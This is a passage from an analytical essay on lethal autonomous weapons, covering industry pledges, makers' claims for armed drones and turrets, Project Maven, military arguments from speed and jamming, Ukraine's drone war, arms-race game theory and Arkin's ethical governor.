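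A few signatories had closer ties to the military. Musk's SpaceX had launched an American spy satellite that May. Junyang Woon, who ran a drone company in Singapore, was a former naval warfare officer. Alain Garnier had founded ARISEM, a French software firm later bought by the defence group Thales, which was the list's closest link to a large arms maker. The list did not include Raytheon, Dassault, MiG or BAE Systems, which Morris named as firms with autonomous weapons or their precursors available or under development.

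The arms makers' absence from the letter is weak evidence of what they thought. Walsh had approached company founders, and Raytheon's had died long before. More than a year before the letter, BAE's chairman had spoken against removing humans from the decision to kill.

### Clearpath Robotics

Clearpath Robotics is the most informative signatory because it had military business to lose. The Canadian firm set out to build mine-clearing robots, and The New Atlantis (2015) reported that its clients included armed forces and major military contractors. Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) lists the Canadian and American defence departments among them. In August 2014, when it had 56 employees, Clearpath promised not to make "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". It was the only company to have formally called for a ban before Walsh's 2017 letter.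 Ryan Gariepy, the co-founder who drafted the promise, was the first to sign that letter.

Clearpath defined a killer robot as a system in which a human does not make the final decision to take potentially lethal action. This definition is strict enough that a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably count as a killer robot, since its supervisor can only veto a launch. But the company planned to keep selling autonomous machines to armies for logistics, reconnaissance and rescue, and it did not rule out building an armed robot whose operator approves every shot.

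Its staff had debated the question at length. They granted that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a frightened person. But they thought a robot would never refuse an inhumane order, and that no computer in the foreseeable future could judge whether a target was legitimate or an attack proportionate. They also expected owning such weapons to make people value human life less.

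Clearpath's promise covered what the company built but not what its customers did with it. A reconnaissance robot can find targets for someone else to shoot, and an army can mount a gun on an all-terrain vehicle. Clearpath partly closed this gap in 2022, when it joined Boston Dynamics, Unitree and others in signing Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). The principle in that title applies even if a human fires the weapon. The military remained a customer throughout, and Clearpath Robotics (2017) listed it among the company's markets in the same press release that announced Gariepy's signature.

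Gariepy told IEEE Spectrum that he knew of no feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to check. The lack of such a feature makes a ban harder to draft. He wanted engineers to provide a reliable record of who had authorised each lethal action.

### Kalashnikov's neural-network gun

While the founders were signing their letter, Kalashnikov, the maker of the AK-47, was advertising almost exactly the kind of weapon they feared. On 5 July 2017 its spokeswoman, Sofiya Ivanova, announced a "fully automated combat module" in TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017). The module was a gun turret connected to a computer that analysed camera images. Ivanova said its neural networks, which learn from examples, let it identify targets and make decisions.

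Kalashnikov's claims grew during August. Its chief executive, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that the company could not show everything openly, but "I can assure you that the technology is used successfully". Defense Mirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017) reported that he hoped for serial production the following year. On 22 August, the day after Walsh released the letter, TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* (2017) reported that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu had tried the module at an arms fair outside Moscow. Kalashnikov's head of sales said there that the module could work under remote control or independently. In 2018 the company displayed a version on a robot vehicle, and Army Recognition repeated the claim that it could work without an operator.

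The evidence consists of a turret shown at two trade fairs. The announcements came from a spokeswoman, a chief executive and a salesman, who had reason to promote the product and gave no error rates or accounts of trials against realistic targets. Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017) quoted Sergey Denisentsev, an analyst of the Russian arms trade, as saying that the industry was looking for new niches such as robots and would need a "strong promotional effort" to find buyers. Russian state media had exaggerated before. In 2016 Sputnik reported that robots had helped kill 70 fighters in Syria, a story that the investigative group Bellingcat traced to a fake blog entry.

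Later evidence mostly favours the sceptics. In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, Gregory Allen explained why such a gun is hard to build. A neural network needs many training images that resemble what it will encounter in battle, and armies rarely get close enough to enemy vehicles to collect them. Allen also looked at Kalashnikov's KUB-BLA attack drone, which journalists had described as choosing targets with AI. The company's own description was consistent with a human selecting the target on a video feed and the drone merely flying to it. *The State of Autonomy, AI & Robotics for Russia's Ground Vehicles* (Bendett, 2023) found that the ground robots in the Ukraine war were still mostly remote-controlled.

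Robert Work suggested in 2015 that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate" to fully automated weapons because they do not trust their own people. Kalashnikov's advertising fits this prediction rather well, though Russian practice fits it less well, at least up to 2021, when Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army* reported that Russia had many of the same technical problems as the United States and shared its concerns about human control.

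### Taranis

BAE Systems, the largest British arms maker, demonstrated more than Kalashnikov did, though it promised less. Its Taranis was a stealthy experimental drone about the size of a Hawk training jet. BAE Systems' *Taranis* puts the cost at £185 million, shared by the Ministry of Defence and industry. When the ministry unveiled the drone in 2010, it promised that trained crews on the ground would "at all times" control any such aircraft that entered service.

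Three senior members of the test team described the flights in London in 2016, and AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016) recorded what they said. Taranis had an automatic mode, in which it followed waypoints, a manual backup to bring it home, and an autonomous mode in which, according to the flight test manager Jon Wiggall, it "thinks for itself". An attack in the autonomous mode was meant to go like this:

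1. The drone enters a box of airspace and chooses its own route, steering around any air defences that appear.
2. Its sensor searches for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters.
3. When something matches criteria set before the flight, the drone sends a picture to the ground station.
4. The mission commander looks at the picture and approves or refuses the attack.
5. If the commander approves, the drone sets up the attack and assesses the damage. It attacks again only with authorisation.

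A human was therefore in the loop, and in good company. The ground station held eleven people, including five specialists on the aircraft's systems.

The engineers' account is far more detailed than anything from Kalashnikov, but most of the detail concerns flying. They gave no figures for how often the drone mistook one object for another, and the tests took place over an empty range in Australia. The ministry had not authorised them to discuss the third phase of flights. They described a drone that can search for targets and ask permission, but their account leaves open whether it could tell a tank from a tractor in a village.

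BAE's leaders sounded firmly opposed to removing human commanders. Roger Carr, the chairman, shared a panel with Stuart Russell at Davos in January 2016. *Experts on killer robots at Davos* (2015), an account by the campaigners Stop Killer Robots, quotes him calling the removal of the human "fundamentally wrong" and saying fully autonomous weapons would be "devoid of responsibility". (The page misprints the year.) Sailhan quotes him as wanting an "umbilical link" through which people decide when to deploy a weapon and can stop it.

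Others at BAE left open the possibility of autonomous strikes. Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting* says executives told journalists that the rules of engagement "could change". It also cites a report in *The Times* that the company was working on the assumption that customers might one day require autonomous strikes. Wathall spoke to a member of the development team for *The RAF Drones That Could Kill Without Human Approval* and reported that the human checkpoints could be removed if the law changed.

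Carr may have been sincere, but he also said at Davos that his role was to build what governments specified, not to advocate for equipment, according to The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. If a government stopped requiring the commander's approval, BAE would have to choose between Carr's principle and its customer. Engineering would be little obstacle, since a drone that waits for approval can be reprogrammed not to wait. Kendall had made the same observation about the Israeli tank.

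BAE has since gone further into the business, unveiling Brontanax, an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to complement crewed ones, at the Farnborough air show in July 2026 (Naval News, *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax*). In *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box*, the company still wants autonomous systems to "always leave the right decisions in human hands". That commitment is looser than Carr's because it leaves open which decisions those are.

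### Israeli and South Korean makers

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) had less need to exaggerate, since armies had been buying its Harpy for years. IAI calls the Harpy autonomous and the Harop a "man-in-the-loop" weapon. According to IAI's *MSL HAROP Brochure* (2025), the Harop searches for up to nine hours without prior intelligence, identifies targets and plans its own attack route, while "human-in-the-loop mission control" supervises it and can abort. That wording could describe either an operator who must approve each attack or one who can only call it off.

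*Compliance by Design V*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, observes that Israeli firms generally describe weapons with autonomous functions as having a human in the loop, and it contrasts "industry rhetoric" with "design reality". Other descriptions of the Harop give the machine a larger role. When IAI agreed in 2026 to partner on making both weapons for the American military, The Jerusalem Post described them as designed for "autonomous search and engagement".

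Jungsuk Park, a senior research engineer at South Korea's DODAAM, said in *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016) that it had not been difficult to remove the human from the original Super aEgis II turret, built before customers asked for safeguards: "Technologically it wasn't a problem for us." He was talking about making a gun fire by itself, which is much easier than making it fire only at the right people. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, the turret can detect and fire at people up to three kilometres away and has reportedly been tested on the border with North Korea.

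| Weapon | What the maker advertised | What outsiders could see | The human's role, according to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov module | Identifies targets and decides what to do | A turret at trade fairs | Optional |
| Taranis | Searches alone and attacks after approval | An engineers' account of test flights | Approves each attack |
| Harop | Searches for hours, identifies targets and attacks | Use in combat, reportedly with a human in the loop | Supervises and can abort |
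| Super aEgis II | Detects people and can fire at them | Sales and reported border tests | Unlocks the gun and orders it to fire |

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon wanted technology companies to help it analyse drone video. In April Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its first job was to get software to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in the footage, because the military was recording far more than its analysts could watch.

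Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, told a Defense One conference in July that the department was starting with computer vision because research on self-driving cars had produced "immense breakthroughs". He hoped AI would spread through the entire department. Dale Ormond, a Pentagon research director, told the same conference that he did not expect the department to let AI make decisions on lethal force.

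Of the six steps in an attack, Maven's software helped with detecting objects and beginning to identify them. People still chose the targets and fired. Maven was not an autonomous weapon under any definition then in use, and the founders' letter did not mention anything like it.

It still split the industry. Google had taken on part of the work, and in the spring of 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to pull out. Google's managers argued that the software only flagged images for a human to review. The employees replied, in effect, that drone strikes begin with finding people, and that Google could not control what the military did with the results. Both sides described the software accurately but disagreed about how much responsibility a company bears when its software contributes to a strike without firing the weapon. Clearpath's promise had not addressed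 that question either.

That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other work for armed forces. Microsoft and Amazon kept seeking Pentagon business, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the military.

### What became of the promises

In July 2018 Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman signed a second document from the Future of Life Institute. Unlike the first, it included a promise never to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

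Google dropped its own pledge on weapons in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed both the letter and the later promise, explained the new principles with another executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google's published principles no longer rule out autonomous weapons, though the change does not show that the company builds them.

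Musk later moved closer to weapons work. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, were competing in a Pentagon contest for software that lets a commander direct swarms of drones by voice. A spoken order can leave many decisions to the machine or very few, so entering the contest does not by itself prove that Musk broke the promise he signed in 2018. Still, it is hard to imagine him entering it at the time he signed.

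Anduril, an American arms company founded in 2017, never shared the founders' worry. Its co-founder Palmer Luckey told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armour. According to the programme, the company's weapons have a switch that lets an operator intervene, which would put the human on the loop. Luckey has a point about landmines, but they are among the least discriminating weapons, and most of the signatories would presumably have preferred to compare the robot with a soldier who can tell a bus from an armoured vehicle.

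The sharpest conflict came in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic, whose models it already used on classified networks, permit every lawful use of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. His objection to the weapons was narrower than Clearpath's. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them.

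The Pentagon answered that the law and the department, not a supplier, should set the limits on military technology. When its deadline ran out on 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Clearpath's refusal in 2014 had been broader, yet it kept its military clients. But Clearpath had only declined to build something, while Anthropic was putting conditions on a product the Pentagon already used.

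In a statement that day, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on lawmakers to put the limits into law. He did not side with the Pentagon, but he also opposed leaving the matter to Anthropic, writing that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

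## Speed, jammed radio links and the fear of falling behind

Nearly ten years before Amodei refused the Pentagon, three men with ties to the US Army argued in public that fully autonomous weapons would be critical to national defence. Joseph Brecher was a retired colonel, Heath Niemi a serving one, and Andrew Hill a professor at the Army War College. Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016), in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, wrote that success in future wars would require robots able to kill without a human in the loop. They found the prospect unpleasant but thought competition would force it on everyone. At its strongest, their case has three premises:

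1. A machine that doesn't wait for a person decides faster, and a worse weapon can beat a better one if it acts while its opponent is still deciding.
2. Enemies will attack communications. A drone that needs permission to fire is useless once its radio link fails, while an autonomous one fights on.
3. Some enemy will build these weapons whatever the United States does, because it worries less about the ethics.

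If all three are true, a country that insists on human control risks a decisive defeat, and most governments would rather risk losing control of some weapons than lose a war. The third premise depends on the other two, because a ruthless enemy gains little from a weapon that is neither faster nor harder to jam. Scharre gave only two reasons to take the human out of the loop, speed and lost communications, in the slides that contain Robert Work's question about Terminators.

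### Missiles and ten-second approvals

The argument from speed works best at sea. Suppose a warship's radar picks up missiles 25 kilometres away, and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one and approve a shot at it. (These numbers are illustrative.) Dividing the distance by the missile's speed gives the time the crew has:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it hits the ship | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
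| Approvals that fit, at 10 seconds each | 8 | 2 |
| Approvals that fit if the last interceptor needs 10 seconds to fly out | 7 | 1 |

If four of the fast missiles arrive together, at least two get through without anyone firing at them. The ship could carry more operators, but the attacker can also send more missiles. Bruce Jette, the US Army's head of acquisition, made much the same complaint in January 2019, saying "There's not enough men to put in the loop", according to The Next Web's *US Army’s defense of killer robots* (2019).

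The arithmetic supports a weapon with an automatic mode that a commander switches on and then watches. The commander makes only one decision for the whole attack, and can make it before the first missile appears. Navies had understood this decades earlier, and American policy already allowed it, so missile defence was a rather weak argument for changing that policy in 2017.

Speed is an even weaker argument for letting a machine hunt people. Anything flying at a warship at 850 metres per second is almost certainly a missile. The crew can stop the gun if it malfunctions, and a ten-second delay may sink the ship. A robot searching a town for enemy fighters has to tell them from everyone else, possibly with nobody able to switch it off, and it can often wait ten seconds before firing.

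In a 2017 interview with the magazine Army AL&T, Scharre complained that people in the defence world kept missing this difference. They would say that Aegis already had an automatic mode and ask what the big deal was. He replied that a fully autonomous weapon would be like setting an Aegis ship to automatic, pointing it at enemy territory and having "everybody get off the ship". He did not think such a weapon was necessarily illegal, but he compared it to a hand grenade with a half-second fuse, which he said was legal but a bad idea.

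Ukraine has since shown that a person can still approve each shot against somewhat slower attackers. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes an interceptor drone that shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone in a combat trial in 2026. The operator selected the target with one click and software did the rest, which was 95% of the work according to the headline. Russia's newer jet-powered drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres per hour. At the higher speed, a drone covers 25 kilometres in 150 seconds, which gives a single operator time for fifteen ten-second approvals, too few for a raid by fifty drones.

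### Kendall's tank and Work's reply

The Israeli tank Frank Kendall described falls somewhere between the warship and the robot in the town. It aimed at the source of incoming fire and left only the trigger to a person. Like a ship's defences, it was reacting to an attack that had already begun, but it would be shooting at whoever had fired rather than at missiles, as a ship's gun does.

Kendall's worry is most plausible when the enemy has removed human confirmation from its own weapons. If a gunner takes two seconds to confirm a shot and the enemy needs six seconds to fire again, the delay makes no meaningful difference to the crew. But if an enemy tank returns fire automatically within one second, the gunner may be dead before he has decided whether to shoot.

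However, the tank's sensors show where a shot came from, but not who is there. The source might be a friendly unit that opened fire by mistake, or one gunman on the roof of a full apartment block. Jette's complaint was also unclear about the target. He gave the example of an enemy who fires "a bunch of artillery at me, and I need to fire at them". "Them" could mean the shells, which would make this missile defence, or the guns, which would mean a machine attacking their crews. The Next Web assumed he meant incoming weapons, and objected that no one was campaigning against shooting those down.

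Work answered Kendall that people working with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. In a New York Times interview excerpted in Robohub's *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), he compared the weapons he had in mind to Iron Man rather than the Terminator and said that "there will always be a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. Scharre explains in his slides that such teams combine the speed and precision of machines with human judgment in ambiguous or complicated situations.

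The two officials were partly addressing different questions, since Work was talking about how good the decision is and Kendall about how long it takes. Waiting for a person is worthwhile if the mistakes that person catches would do more harm than the delay. That is usually true for the robot in the town but not for the warship. For the tank, it depends on how fast the enemy shoots back and who else is on the street. As reported, neither man cited a trial that had measured any of this.

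### What a drone can do without its link

Jamming raises a different problem. The operator may have plenty of time to decide, but no way of telling the drone. A drone that has lost its link can still do several things, and most of them don't involve choosing whom to attack:

| After the link fails, the drone | Who chose the target |
|---|---|
| Flies home | Nobody, as there is no attack |
| Flies on to coordinates set before launch | A human, before the flight |
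| Finishes its attack on a vehicle the pilot had locked on to | A human, perhaps seconds earlier |
| Searches for something that matches its stored images and attacks it | The machine |

Only the drone in the last row is clearly a fully autonomous weapon. The others need automatic navigation or steering, which is useful and far less controversial. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the company KrattWorks that works out its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. If it gets lost, it can look for a crossroads it recognises, then go home or fly on through the jamming.

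Scharre thought armed forces would face the real decisions in the last row: how much freedom a drone without a link should have to attack unexpected targets, whether it may shoot back if attacked, and whether it may ever shoot first.

In 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing software to let existing drones work as a group and cope with poor communications. The programme was called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. DARPA also wanted to save manpower. According to its *CODE*, most drones needed a pilot and a sensor operator at all times, plus numerous analysts, and the agency wanted one commander to direct a whole group. The drones would recommend what to do next, and the commander would approve or refuse.

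The programme had not got very far by the end of that year. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, published on 8 January 2018, reports that teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon had flown modified Tigershark drones at China Lake in California. The software controlled the drones' direction, height, speed and sensors. The flights were mainly meant to check the software's architecture and the arrangements for testing it. DARPA had chosen Raytheon to complete the development.

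CODE required the commander's approval to reach the drones by radio, even though the programme existed because the radio might not work. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes later tests in Arizona in which up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones stood in for strike aircraft, with communications and satellite navigation cut off for long periods. The drones kept to the intent of the mission plan "without live human direction" and engaged both planned targets and ones that appeared during the test.

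The air defences were simulated and the drones were surrogates, so this was a long way from a weapon. But an armed version that attacked unplanned targets by itself would apparently have needed approval from the three senior officials under the 2012 directive.

### Ukraine's drones from 2024 to 2026

Nobody in 2017 had good figures on how much jamming would matter in a large war, but the war in Ukraine has since supplied some. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view drones, small explosive craft that a pilot steers through video goggles. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that 43% of his team's sorties hit their target. Russian jamming brought down 31%, and the team's own side accidentally jammed about 3% more.

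Jamming was the largest single problem. Without Russian jamming, the hit rate would have been about 62%, if the 31% of drones lost to it had done as well as the rest. The other failures came from dud warheads, dying batteries, crowded frequencies and pilots who flew into trees. These figures describe only one team, though it worked in a busy sector. In a July 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official gave a similar hit rate of 30% to 50% for most units, and as low as 10% for new pilots. He predicted that AI could raise the hit rate to around 80%.

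He was talking about automatic terminal guidance. The pilot flies towards the target and locks on to its image in the drone's camera. Software then steers the drone at that image, even if jamming or a hill cuts the link. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Hunder (2025) spoke to a pilot called Mex, who had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have hit it without the software. Mex's software was also trained on images of cars and motorcycles, so he could mark a point from two or three kilometres away and the system would adjust its aim to the vehicle. If two vehicles are close together, this presumably leaves some of the choice of target to the software.

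CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation, which includes this last stretch of the flight, raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. Its initial success rate is also far below the 43% that Jajcay counted. A team like his would less than double its success rate, but that would still be a large gain from software that leaves the choice of target to the pilot.

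Few drones had the software at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. The Australian Army Research Centre puts production of first-person-view drones at 4.5 million a year by 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance spread on these small drones during 2025, and that from the spring of 2026 larger drones used it to attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

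In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, though it gave no starting number. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* also describes a trial of seven companies' systems. Each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, in two out of three attempts. Six of the seven passed. The test was not very demanding, since a system that hits half the time would pass half the time, and the ministry reported no jamming, decoys or civilian cars on the course.

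The ministry says a human still makes the decision to strike. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press much the same, saying that existing systems have "task-level autonomy" and are not full killer robots. At long range, it is becoming harder to judge whether a human decides. An expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that an operator can guide a drone to the right area, and the drone then searches for and identifies the target itself. The Pentagon might still call that semi-autonomous if the operator has specified a group of vehicles. The same expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

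Ukraine also counters jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the human fully in control. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jajcay notes that the cable snags, makes the drone harder to fly and, at a length of ten kilometres, roughly doubled the price. It is also no use for a strike 150 miles away. Still, the second premise of the military case was that a drone must either rely on a vulnerable radio link or choose its own targets, and Ukrainian forces have mostly done neither.

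### The race as a game

Brecher and colleagues described the choice between human control and full autonomy as "a sort of prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. They gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a country gains 3 points by automating alone and loses 5 if only its rival automates. Accidents with its own autonomous weapons cost it 1 point. If both automate, the advantages cancel out and both are left with the accidents. Country A's result comes first in each cell:

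| | B keeps human control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, −5 | −1, −1 |

A does better by automating whatever B does. If B keeps human control, A gets 2 points by automating instead of 0. If B automates, A gets −1 by automating instead of −5. B reasons the same way, so both automate and get −1, although both could have had 0 by keeping human control.

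Brecher and colleagues thought better information would help, because players who know each other's choices are more likely to cooperate. But in the game they chose, A still gains by automating even if A knows for certain that B has kept human control. Knowledge helps when the game has many rounds and each side can punish the other for cheating, which is closer to the Cold War arms treaties they gave as an example.

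Now suppose the weapons are much less reliable, and accidents cost 4 points instead of 1:

| | B keeps human control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **A automates** | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

A country that automates alone now loses a point, so A should hold back if B does. If B automates, A should still follow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side will hold back if it trusts the other to, so here information does help. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the loss from accidents is below 3 points and a stag hunt when it is between 3 and 5. Above 5, a country should keep human control whatever its rival does. Which case applies therefore depends on how often the weapons fail and how badly, which nobody knew in 2017. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds a similar split in a game about AI development, which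 can be a prisoner's dilemma if the two players' risks add up and a stag hunt if they don't.

The two-way choice also leaves out supervised automatic weapons. Brecher and colleagues counted any human intervention as human control. If that includes a supervisor's veto, human control need not be slow, as the warship shows. Kevin Schieman, an Army strategist, replied within a week in *Killer Robots: Our Ethics Aren’t the Problem* (2016). He doubted that full autonomy would have a clear advantage over supervised or semi-autonomous weapons in the foreseeable future. He added that autonomous weapons were also vulnerable to hacking and electronic attack, so removing the radio link does not make a weapon safe from interference.

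Russia has also been developing more autonomous weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that resists jamming. By their account, it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Ukraine had reached roughly the same point. Both armies were under enormous pressure to automate, but at least officially, they still had a person choose the target.

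Some countries may see no dilemma, if both sides would rather automate than both hold back. Theorists call this game Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind, about developing AI, in which two reckless players do better than two careful ones in any single round. Over the whole race, careful players expect 59 points each and reckless ones 68, before allowing for the chance that recklessness ruins them. If that chance exceeds about 13%, careful players expect more points than reckless ones.

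Ukraine's position looks closer to Deadlock than to the symmetrical tables above. Russia has far more soldiers, so a promise by both armies to keep relying on people would favour Russia. CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders regard replacing people on the battlefield with machines as a matter of survival.

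## Would machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers do?

Ukrainian commanders want machines to replace soldiers because they are short of soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was concerned about civilians. He thought a robot might one day obey the law of war better than a frightened, exhausted or angry person does. This is in tension with the argument from speed, because Kendall worried about enemies whose weapons fire sooner, while the main attraction of Arkin's robot is that it can risk firing later, or not at all.

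According to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Arkin proposed a project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 from it over three years. He called the project "a hard sell". He planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policymakers about lethal robots in the first year, design a system in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

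### A robot can afford to wait

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gave six reasons why machines might do better than soldiers. The most important is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway holding something may have to shoot before he knows what it is, because he may die if it is a gun. A robot can wait to find out, since the army would lose only the robot if it were shot.

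Robots also don't get angry or panic. They could carry better sensors than human eyes, including radar that sees through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some of them. A robot also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. According to Arkin, this tendency probably contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes in 1988.

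He judged robots against soldiers and didn't expect them to behave perfectly. A machine that sometimes kills civilians would still save lives if soldiers in its place would have killed more. This is a sensible standard, and showing only that machines make mistakes doesn't answer his argument.

But Arkin's best reason applies just as well to a drone with a human pilot. A pilot in Nevada is in no danger from the figure in the doorway, so he can wait too. Arkin replied that distance makes killing easier because people who kill from far away can avoid thinking about the people they kill, and he pointed to reports of drone crews who had misused their weapons. The pilot may therefore be careless, but he can still tell from the screen that a group of men with shovels are digging a well, and Arkin's robot has to be able to do that as well.

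### What soldiers told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers was a report from the Army surgeon general's office. Between late August and early October 2006, a team of health specialists collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines serving in Iraq. Some of the answers were grim:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
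| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the soldiers surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. As Arkin's theory predicts, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported a similar gap between soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems and those who did not.

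None of these figures measures killings. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that the survey defined mistreatment as stealing from non-combatants, hitting or kicking them, or damaging property needlessly. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops with bad thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders and training. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating someone, though she was right to distinguish opinions about torture from acts of torture. The survey is good evidence that many soldiers would cover up a killing, but weak evidence of how often killings happened.

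For evidence on killings, Arkin cited a study of Vietnam veterans. It found that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or helped with the murder of non-combatants. He called the numbers staggering, but the category includes witnesses as well as murderers, so one man shooting a farmer in front of 99 others would add 100 men to it.

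Arkin also cited a study from the Second World War that found that only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed that figure. If it is roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to shoot makes them less effective in combat but also less dangerous to civilians. Clearpath's staff had worried about losing a related restraint, since a robot would never refuse an inhumane order.

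The biggest gap in Arkin's case is that leaders can order the killing of civilians. He listed the reasons people kill civilians in war, which include revenge and recklessness but also genocide, punishing a population, and the belief that killing civilians helps to win. He wrote that such thinking was alien to artificial intelligence. That gives robots an advantage over soldiers who have just lost a friend, but a government that has decided to punish a town only needs its robots to obey. Arkin's robot might prevent the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, but it could prevent the crimes their leaders order only if those leaders left its legal rules switched on.

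### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory wrote those legal rules into software called an ethical governor. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The software sits between the program that decides what the robot should do and the hardware that does it. It can only allow, alter or block an attack, never propose one.

It takes in the proposed attack, reports from the sensors, outside intelligence about the area, and two sets of rules. Rules from the law of war sit in a long-term store, and two people must give permission to change them. Rules for the current mission sit in a short-term store. The governor then works through these steps:

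1. **Certainty.** The sensor software puts each possible target in a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and attaches a measure of certainty, λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold, τ. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
2. **Facts.** The governor turns what it knows into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
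3. **Prohibitions.** It checks every active prohibition against these statements. If a single one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. **Obligations.** It looks for a standing order that requires the attack. If there is none, the robot leaves the target alone, even if attacking it would be lawful.
5. **Weapon and aim.** It searches for the combination that does least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that does too much.
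6. **Report.** If it blocks an attack, it tells the operator which rule was responsible. If an identified target has surrendered or been wounded, it reclassifies him as a non-combatant and asks friendly forces to take him prisoner.

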